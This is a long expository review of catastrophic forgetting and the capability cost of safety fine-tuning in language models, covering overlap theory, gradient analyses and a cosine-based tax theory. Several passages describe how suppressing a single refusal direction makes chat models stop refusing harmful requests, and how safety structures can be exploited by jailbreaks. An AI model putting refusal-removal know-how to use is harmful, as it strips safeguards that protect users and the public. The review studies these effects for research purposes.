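In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a report on a 1993 workshop, French added that forgetting is worst when high overlap in the hidden layer combines with a large error on the new material. A network that already gives nearly the right answer to a new item needs only small weight changes, which do little damage even if the overlap is high. A forecast based on overlap alone would predict too much forgetting in this case.

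The workshop's subtitle was "Can it be predicted, can it be prevented?", but the report covers prevention far more than prediction. French gives no formula for the size of a loss and no predictions checked against later training. He does report that one remedy, sharpening, failed on large data sets because patterns with only a few active units offer too few distinct combinations.

French replaced sharpening with prototype biasing, which used a second network to learn a typical hidden pattern, or prototype, for each required output. The method pushed the hidden pattern for each new item towards the prototype for its output, and away from the previous item's pattern if the two items needed different outputs. The resulting patterns used many units but were still well separated, and forgetting fell significantly. Reducing overlap therefore did not require nearly inactive hidden layers, which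 makes it less likely that sharpening helped only by reducing activity.

### What pretraining changes

The networks in most of these experiments began with random weights. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington argued in 1993 that this was unrealistic, because people bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new task. They compared untrained networks with networks that had first learned one-syllable English words, or pairs of English words. Wikipedia's *Catastrophic interference* describes three simulations in which the networks learned a list of consonant-vowel-consonant strings such as JEP, or pairs of such strings, and then a second list.

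Each string activated the hidden units fairly evenly in the untrained networks, but in the pretrained networks most hidden units stayed inactive for any given string, and the activation patterns for different strings overlapped less. Similar strings such as JEP and ZEP still had more overlap than dissimilar ones such as JEP and YUG. Forgetting almost disappeared in the pretrained networks. Hetherington presented the same approach at the 1993 workshop and measured forgetting by relearning time.

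These results fit the overlap explanation, but pretraining probably also changed how much the networks had to learn. A network that has learned the regularities of English spelling can learn JEP with only small changes to its weights. So the comparison can't show whether the networks forgot less because the patterns overlapped less, because the error on the new strings was smaller, or both.

Pretraining doesn't always prevent forgetting. Ratcliff tried a version of the recognition model with previously learned memories, and it still forgot. Whether pretraining helps may depend on how well it matches the new material, since the networks it helped, McRae and Hetherington's, were trained on real words before wordlike strings. That would also fit Xie and colleagues' results on reasoning models, where rewording refusals in the model's own style removed much of the capability loss.

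### Larger models

The networks of 1990 had at most a few dozen hidden units. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) tested much larger ones, mostly on images. They pretrained the models on about 14 million labelled pictures, then taught them two classification tasks in sequence. The first task used pictures of airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the second used pictures of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

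A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task while learning the second, whereas one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%. In earlier work, a network without protection against forgetting had lost close to 40% on tasks of this kind. The large model also learned ten tasks in a row, each with ten categories, and lost an average of 1.8% per task.

Larger models forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones forgot about as much as smaller ones. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested whether pretrained models forgot less simply because they had learned the first task better. When training on that task was stopped early so that both kinds of model reached the same accuracy, the pretrained ones still forgot less.

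To look for a cause, they measured overlap after the first task and before the second. Their measure compares the activations a that one class of images produces in the model's second-to-last layer with the activations b that another class produces:

overlap = Σ(a·b)² / √(Σ(a·a′)² × Σ(b·b′)²)

The term a·b is the inner product, which is the sum over all units of the product of the two activations. The numerator sums over all pairs of images from different classes, and the two sums in the denominator run over pairs within each class. The measure is 0 if the two sets of patterns are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the measure, so it avoids the problem French's measure has with units whose activations are low.

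For classes from different tasks, the average overlap was 0.907 in a 42.5-million-parameter network trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained network of the same design. Among the pretrained models, overlap also fell as size increased. Ramasesh and colleagues consider this a possible partial explanation for the reduced forgetting. That caution seems about right, because pretraining and size change much else about a model, and the researchers did not vary overlap alone. Their earlier research found the most forgetting at intermediate values of this measure, which contradicts French's claim that interference is directly proportional to overlap.

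These results may not fully apply to safety fine-tuning. In the main experiment, each task had its own output layer, so the two tasks never competed for the same output weights, whereas a language model uses a single output layer for all tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues also saw less forgetting with scale when two image tasks shared an output layer, and they report similar effects in preliminary experiments on language models. But for language, the rate of improvement with model size did not follow the pattern they had found for images.

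More recent measurements show that neither pretraining nor size prevents large losses in language models. Llama 3.1 8B has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest of those image models, but it lost 26 points on instruction following in Sun and colleagues' DPO run. In 2024, van de Ven and colleagues wrote that deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to keep learning without losing earlier skills.

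Refusal training may do more damage than the image tasks because it resembles McCloskey and Cohen's word pairs. A harmful request and a harmless one can have nearly the same wording and form, but the model has to refuse one and answer the other. If so, a forecast would have to measure the conflict between the required responses as well as the overlap between the inputs.

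## Why does overlap cause forgetting in some cases and help in others?

The more two tasks' representations overlap, the more training on one changes the network's outputs on the other. The change helps if both tasks need their outputs to move in the same direction, and hurts if they need them to move in opposite directions. The change is also larger when the network has more left to learn about the new task, and a very similar task often leaves little to learn. This is why several studies found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, although French had suggested that interference rises in proportion to overlap.

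### The effect of one training step

Suppose a network has learned an old task and takes one training step on a new one. The step changes the weights by −η × (new gradient), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For a small step, a Taylor expansion gives the effect on the old task:

change in old loss ≈ −η × (old gradient · new gradient) + ½η² × (new gradient · H × new gradient)

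The inner product in the first term is the gradient overlap. If it is positive, similar weight changes reduce both tasks' losses, so the old loss falls; if it is negative, the changes conflict and the old loss rises. In the second term, H is the curvature of the old loss, or how the old gradient changes as the weights move. The first term dominates when the step is small, unless the gradient overlap is close to zero. A first-order forecast keeps only the first term, which is one reason it can fail over a long run.

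*ACE-Brain-0* (2026), which describes a single model for several kinds of robot, applies the same reasoning to tasks trained together. Each task benefits from its own gradient, and every other task adds a cross term equal to the overlap between the two tasks' gradients. Negative cross terms can slow or reverse progress on the task. Training a separate expert for each robot removes the negative cross terms, but also any benefit from positive ones.

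*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) shows a similar trade-off. It measured gradient overlap between training examples in networks learning Atari games. Negative overlap usually means that learning from one example interferes with another, and positive overlap that it helps. In networks with standard units, some overlap values were clearly non-zero. Units designed to keep most of the gradient at zero brought nearly all the values close to zero, so the examples interfered less but also helped each other less.

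When new learning improves an old task, researchers call it positive backward transfer. Van de Ven and colleagues report that it has been especially hard to achieve in deep networks.

### Activation overlap and agreement of errors

In a linear layer, the gradient overlap splits into two parts. Take a layer with a single output, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Let the loss be half the squared error, where the error is the output minus the target. The gradient for an input is then its error times its list of activations, so:

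old gradient · new gradient = (old error × new error) × (old activations · new activations)

The first factor is positive if both outputs are too low or both are too high, and negative if one is too low and the other too high. The second factor is the activation overlap, measured here by an inner product. We therefore can't predict from activation overlap alone whether training on the new input will help or harm performance on the old one.

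The hidden units in French's network had activations between 0 and 1, so their overlap could never be negative. Activations in language models can be negative, so their inner product can also be negative, and a forecaster therefore needs to know the signs of both factors.

The same split applies to every weight matrix in a deep network, where the error is the signal that backpropagation passes back to that layer. Two tasks can conflict in one layer and agree in another, and the total gradient overlap is the sum over all layers.

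For the last layer of a language model, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this approximation:

gradient overlap ≈ [(y − p) for old text · (y − p) for new text] × (old hidden representation · new hidden representation)

Here p lists the model's probability for each possible next fragment of text, and y has a 1 for the correct fragment and 0 everywhere else. The full expression has another term that takes much more computation. The approximation omits this term on the assumption that the hidden representations already capture enough of the similarity between fragments.

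We can use this to see how refusal training might affect a harmless request. Suppose a model can begin its answer only with "Sure" or "Sorry", and gives "Sure" a probability of 80% for both a harmless request and a harmful one that resembles it. "Sure" is correct for the harmless request, so y − p is (0.2, −0.2). Refusal training makes "Sorry" correct for the harmful request, so y − p there is (−0.8, 0.8). The inner product of the two is −0.32, so if the hidden representations overlap positively, learning to refuse the harmful request makes the model worse at answering the harmless one.

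If the developers had instead trained the model to begin its reply to the second request with "Sure", the inner product would have been 0.08, and the training would have helped with the harmless request. The requests and their representations are the same in both cases, so no measure of activation overlap could distinguish the two cases.

### Damage to something already learned

If the network already gives exactly the right answer to an old input, the old error is zero. The old gradient is then zero as well, and so is the first-order term, however large the activation overlap is. Any damage comes from the curvature term. In the linear layer, one step on the new input gives:

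old loss after the step = ½ × (η × new error × activation overlap)²

The damage grows with the square of the overlap, so doubling the overlap quadruples the loss.

Suppose a layer has three activations and one output, and its output for the old input (1, 1, 0) is right. The network has to raise its output by 1 for a new input, (1, 0, 1). Adding 0.5 × (1, 0, 1) to the weights does this, because the inner product of the new input with itself is 2. The old input shares one active unit with the new one, so its output also rises, by 0.5. The loss on the old input goes from zero to ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

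The table compares this with three other new inputs. In each case, training continues until the new output is correct:

| New input | Required change in its output | Activation overlap with old input | Shift in old output | Old loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| (1, 1, 0) | +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | None | 2 | 0 | 0 |

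In the first three rows, more overlap means more forgetting. The third row resembles McCloskey and Cohen's word lists, where nearly the same input suddenly needed a different answer. The last row is an exception because the network already gives the right answer and has nothing to learn, even though the overlap is as high as it can be.

Overlap can also help if the old answer was slightly wrong. Suppose the output for (1, 1, 0) had started 0.5 too low. Learning the new answer for (1, 0, 1) would raise that output by 0.5 and reduce its loss from 0.125 to zero. If the output had started 0.5 too high, the same step would have increased its loss from 0.125 to 0.5.

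Xie and colleagues' reworded refusals did less damage, perhaps partly because a model already gives text in its own style a fairly high probability, which makes the new error smaller.

Gradient overlap is hard to interpret when one gradient is close to zero. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained simulated electrical networks on one task and then on a second, which ranged from identical to the first to fully reversed. As the second task approached the full reversal, the gradients increasingly opposed each other and forgetting increased. But for tasks in between, the measured direction varied more, partly because one gradient could be very small. The paper therefore treats gradient overlap as a local sign of conflict, not a complete theory of forgetting.

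A language model's predictions are rarely exactly right, so most of its abilities have non-zero gradients. If its earlier training had fully converged, those gradients would cancel out across the training data. To first order, a step that helped some old abilities would then have to harm others. This might partly explain why safety training raised some of Llama's scores and lowered others, although benchmarks are not a representative sample of its training data.

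### Extending the analysis to whole networks

In the linear example, the activations stay fixed, but training a deep network changes them. One way to handle this is to replace the activations for an input x with a much longer list, φ(x), in which each entry is how much the network's output for x would change if one weight increased slightly. In very wide networks, φ(x) stays almost constant during training, and the network behaves like a linear model with φ(x) as its input. The inner product φ(x) · φ(x′), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output for x.

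Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, used this approach to calculate the effect of training fully on a new task. For two tasks, their result amounts to:

forgetting = ‖Σ × O × M × r‖²

- **r** lists the errors that the network makes on the new task before training on it.
- **M** converts those errors into changes along the main directions of the new task's φ lists.
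- **O**, the overlap matrix, compares those directions with the main directions of the old task.
- **Σ** gives more weight to directions along which the old task's examples vary most.

Forgetting is zero if O is zero, because the tasks use separate directions, or if r is zero, because the network already performs the new task perfectly. The first and last rows of the worked example show these two cases.

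Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the squared change in the network's outputs on the old task, so an improvement counts as forgetting too. Their formula can therefore predict how much the outputs on an old task will change, but not whether the alignment tax will be positive or negative.

They also derived a simpler upper limit on forgetting, which depends on the smallest angle between the two tasks' sets of directions, and concluded from it that forgetting increases as tasks align. To test this, they trained networks on 15 versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, each with the digits rotated by a different amount. Accuracy on the first version fell less when the largest value in the overlap measure was lower.

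That only modestly supports the theory. The analysis assumes that the kernel stays constant, but Doan and colleagues found that it kept changing on the digit datasets. The result may still hold as a rule of thumb, but the experiment does not confirm the explanation behind it.

### Why intermediate similarity can be worst

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, varied task similarity more directly. They trained networks to sort small photographs into two categories, plus a third for other images. They then blended the images and labels of this first task with those of a very different second task, in varying proportions, and trained the networks on the blends. The networks forgot the first task most at intermediate proportions. Because the blending changed the images and the required answers together, the experiment can't separate the effect of activation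 overlap from that of agreement of errors.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, explain how such a peak can arise. They studied linear models with more weights than needed to fit the data, and trained them fully on one task and then on another. They assumed that a single set of weights could solve both tasks, so the tasks never contradicted each other.

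In the simplest case, each task has one input, and θ is the angle between the two inputs. After the first task, any remaining error in the weights lies at right angles to the old input. Two things then happen:

1. The new input reveals a share of that error proportional to sin θ, and training corrects it with a step along the new input.
2. A share of the step proportional to cos θ affects the old output.

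The old output therefore shifts in proportion to sin θ × cos θ. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, where the model still has a lot to learn and much of that learning also changes the old output. At smaller angles the overlap is higher, but the model has already learned most of what it needs from the first task. At larger angles it has more to learn, but learning it has less effect on the old task.

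Averaged over both tasks, the largest possible squared error is ½ × cos²θ × sin²θ after one round of training. Evron and colleagues extended this to cases in which the model alternates between the two tasks. Their formula gives these worst-case values:

| Angle between the tasks | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 30° | 0.094 | 0.0005 |
| 45° | 0.125 | Below 0.0001 |
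| 60° | 0.094 | Below 0.0001 |
| 75° | 0.031 | Below 0.0001 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

After ten rounds, forgetting is greatest at an angle of about 13 degrees, when the tasks are similar, because each round corrects only a little of the remaining error. This maximum is much smaller than after one round.

When tasks have many inputs, the two sets of directions have several angles between them. Evron and colleagues proved that the model is guaranteed to forget nothing, whatever the correct answers are, only if every angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

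For two tasks, the exact formulas of Evron and colleagues and Doan and colleagues are equivalent apart from a scaling factor. The apparent contradiction comes from the simpler upper limit. Evron and colleagues give an example in which the second task contains the first task's only input, with the same answer, plus one new input. The model forgets nothing, but the upper limit still allows an error of 0.25. The limit is correct but loose, so a high value doesn't show that forgetting will be high.

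The safe result at zero degrees holds only if the tasks are compatible. Refusal training can teach the model a new answer to a request it previously answered, as in the third row of the worked example. In that case, the damage is greatest when the overlap is highest.

Comparing tasks in pairs can also miss damage that builds up over a long sequence. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which each task differs only slightly from the one before, but the last is almost at right angles to the first. A model trained on such a sequence can forget nearly everything it learned from the early tasks. A team that applies many rounds of further training would therefore need to compare the final round with both the original capabilities and the previous round.

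### Different kinds of similarity

Two tasks can be similar in the features they need or in how they use those features. For example, sorting digits into odd and even needs much the same features as sorting them into high and low, but combines them differently. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can use them in the same way. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) varied these two kinds of similarity separately.

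In their experiments, a fixed "teacher" network provides the correct answers for each task, and a "student" network learns to reproduce them. The researchers can set the similarity of two tasks exactly by choosing the teachers' weights. In the first experiment, each teacher had one hidden unit. The student had two, enough to learn both tasks, and separate output weights for each task.

Forgetting was worst when the two teachers' features were moderately similar. With unrelated features, performance on the first task held up for a while and then declined slightly. With identical features, it declined quickly at first but then partly recovered. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student can easily assign separate units to unrelated tasks but has trouble separating tasks that are partly correlated.

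They then used much wider networks and varied both kinds of similarity. Which combination caused the least forgetting depended on when they measured it. The peak loss during training was lowest when the tasks had unrelated features but used them in the same way. The loss at the end of training was lowest when the tasks were identical. Stopping early can therefore change which capability looks most damaged, even if the overlap measured before training is the same.

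*Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction in a linear model. A single similarity score between safety training and a capability can't capture the distinction, because two pairs of tasks could have the same score for different reasons.

### Similarity depends on what the network has learned

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran two experiments with photographs, and the results initially seemed to contradict each other. In the first, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object and then learned a second pair of categories. It forgot less if the second pair were also objects than if they were animals. In the second, the network learned two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, then trained on two more kinds of object. It forgot the original objects more than the animals.

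The researchers propose that the first network represented animals and objects similarly because it never had to distinguish them. All the second tasks therefore overlapped heavily with the first task, and the less similar ones caused more forgetting. The second network had learned to represent animals and objects differently, so training on objects had little effect on animals. On this account, forgetting peaks at intermediate overlap, and the two experiments fall on opposite sides of that peak.

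To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues added a category of miscellaneous images to the first stage of training, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and the network then forgot less. This is better evidence than comparing existing tasks because the researchers changed the representations deliberately, although the extra images could also have affected the network in other ways.

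Their analysis holds the activations fixed and trains only the last layer, as in the linear example above. They based this on tests in which the layers nearest the output caused most of the forgetting. Restoring those layers to their state before the second task recovered much more accuracy than restoring the earliest layers. In this simplified model, activation overlap is necessary for forgetting but not sufficient, because more training on identical data does no harm.

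Another of their experiments comes closer to forecasting which capability will suffer. A network learned to sort images into six groups: electrical devices, food containers, vehicles, large carnivores, medium mammals and small mammals. The researchers then continued training with different species in the medium and small mammal groups, such as raccoons instead of foxes. Among the four unchanged groups, the network's performance fell most on large carnivores.

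This fits the factorization. Pictures of bears and raccoons probably activate many of the same units, but training on raccoons raises the score for "medium mammal" and lowers the score for "large carnivore". All six groups also shared one output layer, as in a language model.

By the same reasoning, refusal training should particularly affect harmless requests that look harmful. In the opening example, though, Llama lost more on instruction following than on XSTest, which includes such requests. A forecast based on topic alone would probably have missed the larger loss.

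### When does more overlap fail to mean more forgetting?

The rule that more overlap causes more forgetting works best when the new task requires changes that conflict with the old answers, and the amount of change is the same however similar the tasks are. The rule fails when the tasks agree, or when greater similarity leaves less to learn. More recent studies suggest that the effect of overlap also depends on the size of the network relative to its data, and on how much the network's representations change.

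*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analysed linear models in which the second task is a randomly transformed version of the first. When the model had many more weights than the data required, intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting. When it had barely enough weights to fit the data, forgetting fell steadily as similarity rose. The paper also reports supporting results in neural networks trained on images with shuffled pixels.

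It isn't clear which case describes safety fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B has far more weights than it needs to fit 10,000 safety examples, but it learned its general abilities from a vast amount of text. We can't assume that forgetting will peak at intermediate similarity just because the safety dataset is small.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) finds that networks forget little when their features barely change during learning, which is also when the tangent-kernel account is a good approximation. As task similarity varies, a network can switch to changing its features substantially and forgetting much more. Substantial feature change helped only when the tasks were very similar. Because features can change during training, so can their overlap, and a measurement taken beforehand may soon be out of date.

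*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) offers a more detailed explanation of the peak at intermediate similarity. Tasks interfere most when they use the same features but need to represent them in different directions, and less when they use separate features. A count of shared features would miss this difference in direction. In the simplified models studied, adding layers made the damage from shared but misaligned features much worse.

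Some experiments find the opposite of French's rule. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), networks learned a first task, four intervening tasks and then a final task that shared some categories with the first. They forgot more of the first task when the final one shared fewer categories with it. Overlap may have helped here because the shared categories refreshed what the networks already knew.

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant independent effect of task similarity on forgetting. At two of the three levels of task complexity it tested, average forgetting increased as similarity fell past the midpoint. At the third, forgetting stayed about the same, although the range of similarity there was limited. A relationship between overlap and forgetting measured on simple tasks may therefore not carry over to complex ones.

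## Can the loss be computed from the angle between safety and capability directions?

The angle is enough to work out whether a small push towards safety would raise or lower a capability, provided we keep the sign of its cosine, but not by how much. Young's theory of the alignment tax squares the cosine and so loses the sign. To forecast a drop in benchmark points, we would also need to know how far training will move the model's activations, in which direction, and how strongly the capability responds. Young measures none of these, and researchers disagree about whether safety has a direction of its own.

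### Safety and capabilities as directions

Young looks at one layer of a model, where each input produces a list of d activations. The number d is the model's width, which is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. We can treat the list as a point in a space with d dimensions. Young adopts the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept has its own direction in this space, so moving the point along that direction strengthens the concept. The theory needs three things:

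- **A safety direction, v.** Moving the activations along v makes the model safer.
- **A direction for each capability, c.** This is the direction in which a small move would raise the capability's score fastest. It is a gradient, taken with respect to the activations instead of the weights.
- **A limit, B,** on how far training can move the activations.

Both directions have length 1. If training moves the activations by δ, then:

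safety gain = v · δ

capability change = c · δ

Unlike French's activation overlap, the inner product c · δ distinguishes help from harm, because c points towards better performance.

The limit B stands for the penalty in RLHF and DPO on moving far from the model's original output probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so a forecaster would have to estimate B in some other way. Young also assumes that moving the activations is penalized equally in every direction. If it isn't, stretching the space to compensate keeps the theory valid but changes the angles.

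Young then defines a tax rate for each capability, where α is the angle between the two directions:

tax rate = (v · c)² = cos²α

The rate is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. For several capabilities, the joint rate is the squared length of v's projection onto the space their directions span.

Young notes that the joint rate can be smaller than the sum of the separate rates. It can also be much larger. Suppose two capability directions lie in the same plane as the safety direction, 80 degrees to either side of it. A forecaster who checked them one at a time would find a rate of only 0.03 for each, but the joint rate is 1, so a team that held both capabilities exactly fixed could gain no safety.

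### The trade-off curve

Young's main result is the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability, which we can call x. The derivation needs only Pythagoras:

1. Split the movement δ into a part along c and a part at right angles to it. The part along c equals x.
2. The whole movement has length B at most, so the other part has length √(B² − x²) at most.
3. Split v in the same way. It has a part cos α along c and a part sin α at right angles to it.
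4. The safety gain is largest when the rest of the movement points entirely along that second part of v.

This gives:

largest safety gain = x cos α + √(B² − x²) sin α

For every x between −B and B, some movement reaches this limit. Holding the capability fixed sets x to zero, which leaves a gain of B sin α, or B√(1 − tax rate).

The table gives the largest safety gain for a movement of length 1 when the cosine is −0.6 and when it is +0.6:

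| Capability change | Safety gain, cosine −0.6 | Safety gain, cosine +0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| −0.3 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| +0.3 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| +0.6 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

When the cosine is −0.6, a team that accepts no capability loss gets 80% of the possible safety gain, and one that accepts half the capability loss that comes with the full gain gets 94%. In this theory, a team can therefore avoid a moderate conflict while giving up little safety gain, if training finds the best movement. Ordinary safety training isn't designed to find it, although null-space methods are.

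### The missing sign

Both columns of the table have a tax rate of 0.36 and the same safety gain of 0.8 when the capability is held fixed. If the team instead moves the activations straight along v without protecting the capability, safety rises by 1 in both cases, but the capability falls by 0.6 in the first and rises by 0.6 in the second. The alignment tax is therefore positive in the first case and negative in the second.

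Young nevertheless describes a high rate as a loss, writing in the definition that any safety gain at a rate of 1 requires losing capability, and later describing an angle near zero as a nearly one-to-one loss. But at an angle of zero, the paper's curve reduces to "safety gain = capability change", so safety and capability rise together, and the one-to-one loss occurs at 180 degrees.

The slip may be explained by one of Young's examples, in which advanced chemistry overlaps with knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds. If v measured the amount of dangerous knowledge, safety training would move against v, and a positive cosine would mean a loss. But Young defines a safety gain as movement along v. Only the proposed tax rate drops the sign. The paper's other formulas keep it, as shown by the "negative tax" result, in which improving a capability adds to safety.

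The squared cosine instead measures how much safety a team gives up by holding a capability fixed. This amount is the same whether the capability would otherwise have improved or degraded.

Young keeps the sign when analysing two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Let ρ be the cosine between the goals' directions, and let a and b be their cosines with a capability. With the capability held fixed, the cosine between the goals becomes:

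(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose ρ is 0, a is 0.6 and b is −0.6. Protecting the capability raises the cosine between the two goals from 0 to 0.56, and Young concludes that protection eases the conflict between them. However, the formula measures each goal against a new maximum, which protection has lowered. A movement of length 1 can advance both goals by at most 0.71 with or without protection, so protection neither helps nor hurts here. If a and b are both 0.6, protection cuts the gain on each goal from 0.71 to 0.37.

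### From an angle to a benchmark score

Restoring the sign gives only the direction of change. For a small movement, a forecast in points would be:

change in score ≈ slope × distance moved × cosine between c and the movement

The slope is how fast the score rises as the activations move along c. Young scales every capability direction to length 1, which discards the slope, so two capabilities with the same angle can lose very different numbers of points. Calculating a slope requires a score that changes smoothly, such as the probability of the right answer, rather than the number of correct answers, which changes in jumps.

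The formula uses the cosine between c and the direction in which training actually moves the activations, which may not be along v. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, DPO damaged Llama's instruction following far more than supervised training did. Both runs started from the same model, so v and c measured beforehand would give the same tax rate for both. The difference must come from how far training moved the activations, or in which direction.

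Training also moves the activations by different amounts for different inputs, but Young uses a single average movement. Young acknowledges this and adds that the directions may also rotate during a large change.

Young runs no experiments but shows that the theory fits earlier results, including the reasoning losses Huang and colleagues reported. The theory attributes those losses to overlap between the representations for reasoning and safety, but nobody had measured the angle between them, so the overlap is inferred from the loss. Young says these results are not evidence for the theory, because any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would also fit them.

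### What should change in wider models

The most testable part of the theory concerns model size. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the directions of unrelated concepts can't all be at right angles. Young splits the joint tax rate into an overlap that the tasks themselves create and an overlap due to this crowding:

joint tax rate ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

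Here τ₀ is the sum of the squared cosines that would remain in an infinitely wide model, and m′ is the number of capabilities unrelated to safety. The second term arises because the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. With 100 unrelated capabilities, this term is 2.4% at a width of 4,096 and 1.2% at twice that width. If m′ grows in proportion to the width, the term doesn't shrink.

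Young suggests that persuasive writing may permanently overlap with safety, because persuading and manipulating people require the same skills. To find such cases, a developer would plot the tax on each task across models of different widths. The overlap is part of the task if the tax levels off above zero, and incidental if the tax keeps falling.

The sign of the cosine also changes this prediction. A random cosine is as likely to be positive as negative, so crowding should help about half of the unrelated capabilities and harm the other half. The change in a capability also depends on the cosine itself, whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d with width d. Halving a typical loss would therefore take four times the width, if the slope and the distance moved stay the same.

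*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides some support for the crowding term. They found that open language models from four families fit a theory in which squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/d. But they studied the vectors that represent fragments of text, and safety and capability directions may behave differently.

InstructGPT's losses on reading comprehension were greatest in the largest model, which would suggest a permanent overlap by Young's test. But InstructGPT was trained mainly for helpfulness, and the largest model probably had more reading ability to lose. Width may also affect how models represent safety. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) links the high dimension of large models to linear safety structures that attackers can exploit. If v changes with width, a trend in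 the tax could reflect that change instead of reduced crowding.

### Does refusal have a direction?

Young's assumption of a single safety direction rests largely on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In every model, they found one direction that controlled refusal. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was suppressed, and refused harmless ones when it was strengthened, including a question about the physical benefits of yoga.

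They also tested what the models could do without this direction. The table gives the change in points for the largest model in each family:

| Model | MMLU | ARC (school science) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

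Knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed, as expected if their directions were nearly at right angles to refusal. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, so refusal and truthfulness seem to point the same way. Moving towards refusal should then raise the TruthfulQA score, but Young's rate is squared, so it would count the overlap as a loss. The drops are small, though, and TruthfulQA partly tests safety itself, because it includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes.

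This experiment removes one direction from a finished model. Safety training can move activations in many other directions, so it can affect knowledge and mathematics much more.

More recent work complicates the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* describes two studies from 2025. One found families of directions that can each control refusal, and the other found that recognizing harm and refusing have separate directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. But steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction may therefore be a reasonable summary of how much a model refuses, even if it misses differences between kinds of refusal.

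Finding the right direction is also difficult. Young proposes to measure v and c by probing, or finding the direction that best detects a concept in the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether that direction is also the best at changing behaviour. In three models, they compared directions that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally, which is close to giving each the same limit B. For truthfulness, the best detector was 21 to 64% as effective at changing behaviour as the difference between average activations. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well.

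Their results also support part of Young's arithmetic. In all six combinations of model and concept, a linear calculation correctly predicted which directions would steer best. The calculation counts only the part of a push that lies along the difference between averages.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a larger gap when they studied how models recognize invented places and people. In Gemma 2 2B, two directions each separated real from invented names almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. Their cosines with a direction that produces refusals were 0.12 and −0.06. A forecaster's choice of detector could therefore change the predicted loss, or even turn it into a gain. The experiment only covered invented names, and nobody has shown that probes for harmful content disagree as much.

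### Training safety into a separate part of the weights

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, looked for separation in the weights. They trained three models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards, paired with safe answers. One version of the training changed all the weights and the other used LoRA. Neither used any general data. All scores are percentages, and lower is better for jailbreaks:

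| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| | All weights | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
| | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| | All weights | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 68.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 40.2 |
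| | All weights | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 39.0 |
| | LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 40.2 |

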